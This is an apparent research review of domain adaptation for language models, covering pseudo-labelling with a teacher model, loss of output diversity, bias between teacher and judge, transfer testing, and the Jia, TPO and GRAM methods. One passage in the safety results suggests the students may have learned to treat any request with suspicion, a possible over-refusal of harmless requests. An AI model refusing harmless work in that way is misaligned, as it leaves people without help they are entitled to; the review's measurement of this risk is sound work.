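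SFT on the news highlights is limited because a model that imitated them perfectly would beat them only half the time. Llama's 54.9% is already close to that, and a much higher score requires training on better examples than the highlights. OLMo-3-7B gained nothing, scoring 39.1% before training and 38.2% after SFT on news.

The order of the SFT stages seemed to matter a great deal. Llama scored 56.4% on news after SFT on news and then Reddit, but only 35.2% after SFT in the reverse order. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that late training on news made the model forget summarising skill it had learned from Reddit. But SFT on news alone reached 54.9% without any Reddit training, so this explanation is incomplete. Each order had only one reported run, so the result needs repeating with other seeds. Mixing the two datasets avoids the question of order.

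### Pseudo-labelling step by step

Pseudo-labelling replaces the human examples and preferences with a stronger model's answers. Karouzos and colleagues did this as follows:

1. They collected prompts from the target domain. For summarisation, these came from a set of about 287,000 news articles.
2. A larger "teacher" model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote three answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.7. Its instructions asked for a summary that was accurate, comprehensive, well structured and suitably concise.
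3. They paired every non-empty teacher answer with the dataset's original answer, and labelled the teacher's as better.
4. The smaller "student" model trained on this data. SFT used only the teacher's answers, DPO and ORPO used the pairs, and KTO used each answer separately. For PPO and GRPO, a reward model learned from the pairs first.
5. As a check, GPT-5-nano compared 200 pairs for each task. It preferred the teacher's answer to the original in 96.5% of news pairs and 97.5% of cooking pairs.

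Nobody compares the answers before labelling them, so the labels record only who wrote each answer. A reward model could therefore learn to recognise the teacher's style or the usual length of its answers instead of quality. It would help to have people compare a sample of pairs and look for cases where the original answer is better.

### Where the gain came from

Pseudo-labelled SFT did slightly better on news than any method that added a preference stage, so most of the benefit came from imitating the teacher's summaries. OLMo's win rate also rose sharply, to about 70.5% with SFT alone.

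The teacher might simply have provided better examples, whatever their subject. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues also had the teacher summarise Reddit posts and trained Llama on those summaries.

| Training data | News win rate, SFT | News win rate, SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original Reddit data | 36.1% | 58.1% |
| Teacher's summaries of Reddit posts | 44.2% | 62.9% |
| Teacher's summaries of news | 83.4% | 78.5% |

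For SFT, better examples from the same domain account for 8 of the 47 points gained, and the switch to news examples accounts for the other 39. For DPO, the split is about 5 and 16 points. The same-domain control is worth copying because without it a tester can't tell whether the model needed better data or data from the target domain.

Training on a tenth of the synthetic data, nearly 29,000 of 287,000 articles, worked about as well as training on all of it. With the smaller set, SFT scored 83.7%, KTO 84.4%, ORPO 82.6% and DPO 77.1%. These results do not show that a few hundred articles would be enough.

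On the cooking forum, pseudo-labelled SFT also beat SFT on people's own answers, though by less than on news.

The safety results were even stronger. Every pseudo-labelled version of Llama except the PPO one responded safely to more than 95% of requests about violence, up from 32.9% for the base model. OLMo reached 95.6% with SFT, but adding DPO on the same synthetic data cut the rate to 63.1%. KTO and ORPO caused no such drop. Because the effect varies by method, a tester should measure safety after each stage.

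These scores do not measure whether the models still help with harmless requests. The teacher's instructions warned that each request might be harmful, and the students trained only on such requests. The students may have learned to treat any request with suspicion.

### The loss of variety

Karouzos and colleagues measured the diversity of summaries of 500 news articles, using the same semantic and syntactic measures as in their comparison of training methods. To measure semantic diversity, they used an embedding model to turn each of an article's 16 summaries into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The similarity of two summaries is the cosine of the angle between their lists. A third measure, logical diversity, uses a model that estimates whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The score is above 1 when contradictions outweigh implications.

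| Llama's training | Semantic | Syntactic | Logical |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on Reddit | 0.46 | 0.86 | 1.08 |
| SFT on Reddit and news | 0.31 | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| SFT on news | 0.30 | 0.77 | 1.10 |
| Pseudo-labelled SFT | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| Pseudo-labelled SFT and DPO | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| Pseudo-labelled SFT and GRPO | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

Semantic diversity fell from 0.46 to 0.07, but the teacher did not cause the whole drop, because SFT on human-written news summaries had already lowered it to 0.30. Some of the variety in the Reddit-trained model's news summaries may also have come from mistakes, since those summaries usually lost to the highlights.

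Low diversity between summaries of one article can be useful. Karouzos and colleagues regard the lower logical diversity as a sign of more consistent facts. However, 16 summaries can all contain the same error, so someone still has to check them against the article.

GRPO kept more variety, and its win rate was only three points lower. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the variety partly to the KL penalty, but that penalty keeps the model close to the pseudo-labelled SFT model, whose semantic diversity was only 0.07, so something else must have increased the diversity.

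Sets of summaries can also have the same average similarity but vary in different ways. Suppose eight of the 16 summaries have one meaning and the other eight have a completely different one. Their semantic diversity is 0.53, the same as for 16 summaries that all differ moderately from one another. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) adds the Vendi Score, which estimates the number of distinct meanings. The score would be 2 for the set with two meanings and about 7.7 for the set that differs moderately throughout.

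The template beginning "The article discusses" recurred across summaries of different articles, which none of these measures compares. The pseudo-labelled DPO model used it for articles about food trends, a Greek island and football technology. Its rate was about 10%, close to the teacher's 10.5%, so the student had copied the template from the teacher without using it more often. The Reddit-trained model's rate was only 0.2%. The count included only exact matches, so it would miss variations on the template.

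The judge missed the template because it saw only one article at a time, and each summary read well on its own. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes the same weakness in any metric that scores each output separately. A tester could instead show a judge ten summaries of different articles from each model and ask which set is more repetitive.

SFT does not have to reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can move a model's diversity towards that of its training data, whether the model starts out more or less diverse than the data. Using several teachers, or asking one teacher for different styles, might therefore help keep the model's outputs varied. Rewarding diversity directly is riskier. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026), models were rewarded for solving mathematics problems in ways that a judge rated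 as different. A second judge, not used in training, rated their solutions as less diverse than those of models trained with ordinary GRPO.

### When the teacher and the judge have similar tastes

If the judge likes the teacher's style, a student that copies the style will score well even if its answers are no better. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured this effect using GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama-3.3-70B as both teachers and judges. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 prompts, and separate students trained on each set of answers. For each pair of teachers, the researchers calculated

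excess = (own judge's win rate − average win rate) / average win rate

The average is of the two judges' win rates for the same student. If GPT-4o gives its own student 60% and Gemini gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the excess is 20% of that average. The score in the table is the average excess for the two students.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
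|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Karouzos and colleagues also used Llama-3.3-70B as the teacher and an OpenAI model as the judge, but the near-zero score in the last row does not show that this pairing is unbiased. The score would also be near zero if GPT-4o and Llama favoured the same style, because each would rate the other's student as generously as its own. The large scores for both when paired with Gemini fit this explanation, so a judge from a different company may not be independent of the teacher.

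SFT is the most affected method. With GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% for SFT and 5.2% for DPO. In a separate test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style reduced the score from 17.5% to 9.0%. A tester could rewrite both sides of each comparison in the same way and check whether the student still leads.

Judges may also favour model-written text in general. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had nine language models compare human and model summaries, some of them from CNN/DailyMail. The researchers kept the lengths similar and ran every comparison in both orders. The judges rarely chose the human summary, and most favoured the model's more strongly when the two shared fewer words. But the study had no human ratings of the same pairs, and the judges may often have been right, because the human summaries in CNN/DailyMail are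 weak.

People's preferences depend on the kind of text. In a small experiment in *AI-AI Bias* (2024), people chose GPT-4's product description over a human-written one in 59 of 197 comparisons, but chose its paper abstract in 167 of 255. The 83% win rate on news therefore needs to be checked with human judges. The most useful comparison would be between the pseudo-labelled model and the Reddit-trained DPO model, because neither summary would be a highlight.

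### Why a third dataset is necessary

Once a model has trained on news articles, its score on other articles from the same collection measures performance on the kind of data it trained on. Le and colleagues count a test as zero-shot transfer only if no target examples were used to train the labelling model, generate its labels or tune the reward model. Testers who want to claim zero-shot transfer should also avoid using target examples to choose checkpoints or settings.

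Testers should evaluate the adapted model on held-out target data, to see whether the adaptation worked, and on a dataset not used for adaptation, to see whether the improvement extends further. If they adapted the model to CNN/DailyMail, they could use XSum to test it on other news and SAMSum to test it on a different kind of text. For safety, the unused data could be requests about fraud, along with some harmless requests. Testers should also run the same tests on the unadapted model to calculate the gain on each.

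For models trained only on pseudo-labelled target data, the original source data can serve as the third dataset. Llama's pseudo-labelled SFT model was not trained on any Reddit posts, but its summaries beat the references on 95.7% of them. Compared with the base model, it gained 67.4 points on news and 50.7 on Reddit, a ratio of 0.75. In log-odds, which account for the 100% ceiling, the gains were almost equal, at 3.27 and 3.30. The improvement carried over from news to Reddit, at least according to this judge.

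The safety results show the same pattern. After training on requests about violence, the pseudo-labelled Llama models, again except the PPO one, responded safely to over 99% of requests about cybercrime. The weak transfer from cybercrime to violence in the same study may therefore have been due more to the original training data than to the difference between the two subjects.

This option is not available after mixed SFT, because the model has then trained on both datasets.

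### Methods that need few or no target preferences

Some methods try to prepare a model for new domains during the original training. Jia (2024), in *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning*, trains one reward model across many domains. An ordinary reward model learns to rank pairs of answers. Jia's learns to give scores that are useful for training a language model, through two nested steps:

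1. In the inner step, a language model trains on example answers from one domain. The loss for each answer is −exp(r(x, y)/β) · log π(y|x), which is SFT with more weight on answers that the reward model scores highly.
2. In the outer step, the reward model changes so that the resulting language model gives higher probability to the preferred answer in that domain's preference pairs.

An answer with a reward of 1 gets 2.7 times the weight of an answer with a reward of 0 when β = 1, but only 1.13 times when β = 8. For a new domain, the reward model stays fixed and only the inner step runs, so the method needs example answers from that domain but no preferences.

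Jia tested this on questions from 18 Reddit forums, training on 15 and testing on the other three in each round. GPT-4 compared the answers of an 11-billion-parameter model with people's preferred answers. The average win rate across forums was 55% for SFT, 57% for DPO, 60% for the better of two PPO versions and 67% for Jia's method, which came first on every forum. The forums share a website and a format, so this is a smaller change than moving from Reddit to news. The method needs preferences from many source domains, though the forums in TL;DR might provide them.

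*TPO* uses no target data at all. Ordinary DPO minimises the average loss on the training pairs, while TPO minimises the worst loss that limited changes to those pairs could cause. It allows for three kinds of change:

- The mix of topics may change, so training gives more weight to groups of examples with a high loss.
- The wording may change, so training slightly alters the numerical representation of each prompt in the direction that increases the loss most.
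- People's preferences may change, so training assumes that up to a share ρ of the labels could be reversed.

The last of these changes the DPO loss for a pair to

log(1 + e^(−M)) + ρ · max(M, 0)

where M is the expression inside σ in the DPO loss, the margin by which the model favours the preferred answer. Ordinary DPO always benefits from a larger margin. Here the best margin is log((1 − ρ)/ρ), or 2.2 when ρ is 0.1, so the model has less reason to become overconfident.

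The table shows how much TPO improved on DPO in the share of answer pairs ranked correctly. The last column averages four tests with changed data.

| Model | Gain on familiar data (points) | Gain on changed data (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | 5.2 |

For the Qwen models, TPO helped mainly on changed data, as intended. For the Llama models, it helped about as much or more on familiar data, so it seems to be a better training method in general. The researchers chose TPO's settings using only familiar data, which makes this a fair transfer test. But the changes were mild, and ordinary DPO lost only one to four points. The wording test, for example, replaced at most one word per prompt with a synonym. The benchmark also measured how well the models ranked answers rather than how well they wrote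 them, so TPO still needs to be tested on summaries or toxicity.

If a tester can afford a few thousand preference labels on the new data, adding unlabelled data can help train a more accurate reward model. *GRAM* (2025) trains a reward model first on unlabelled pairs of answers, then on a small labelled set. With 100,000 unlabelled pairs of Reddit summaries and 5,000 labelled summarisation pairs, its accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 56.5% for a reward model without the first stage. For news, a tester could generate the unlabelled pairs cheaply and spend the labelling budget on 5,000 pairs for training, with a separate labelled set for the final test.
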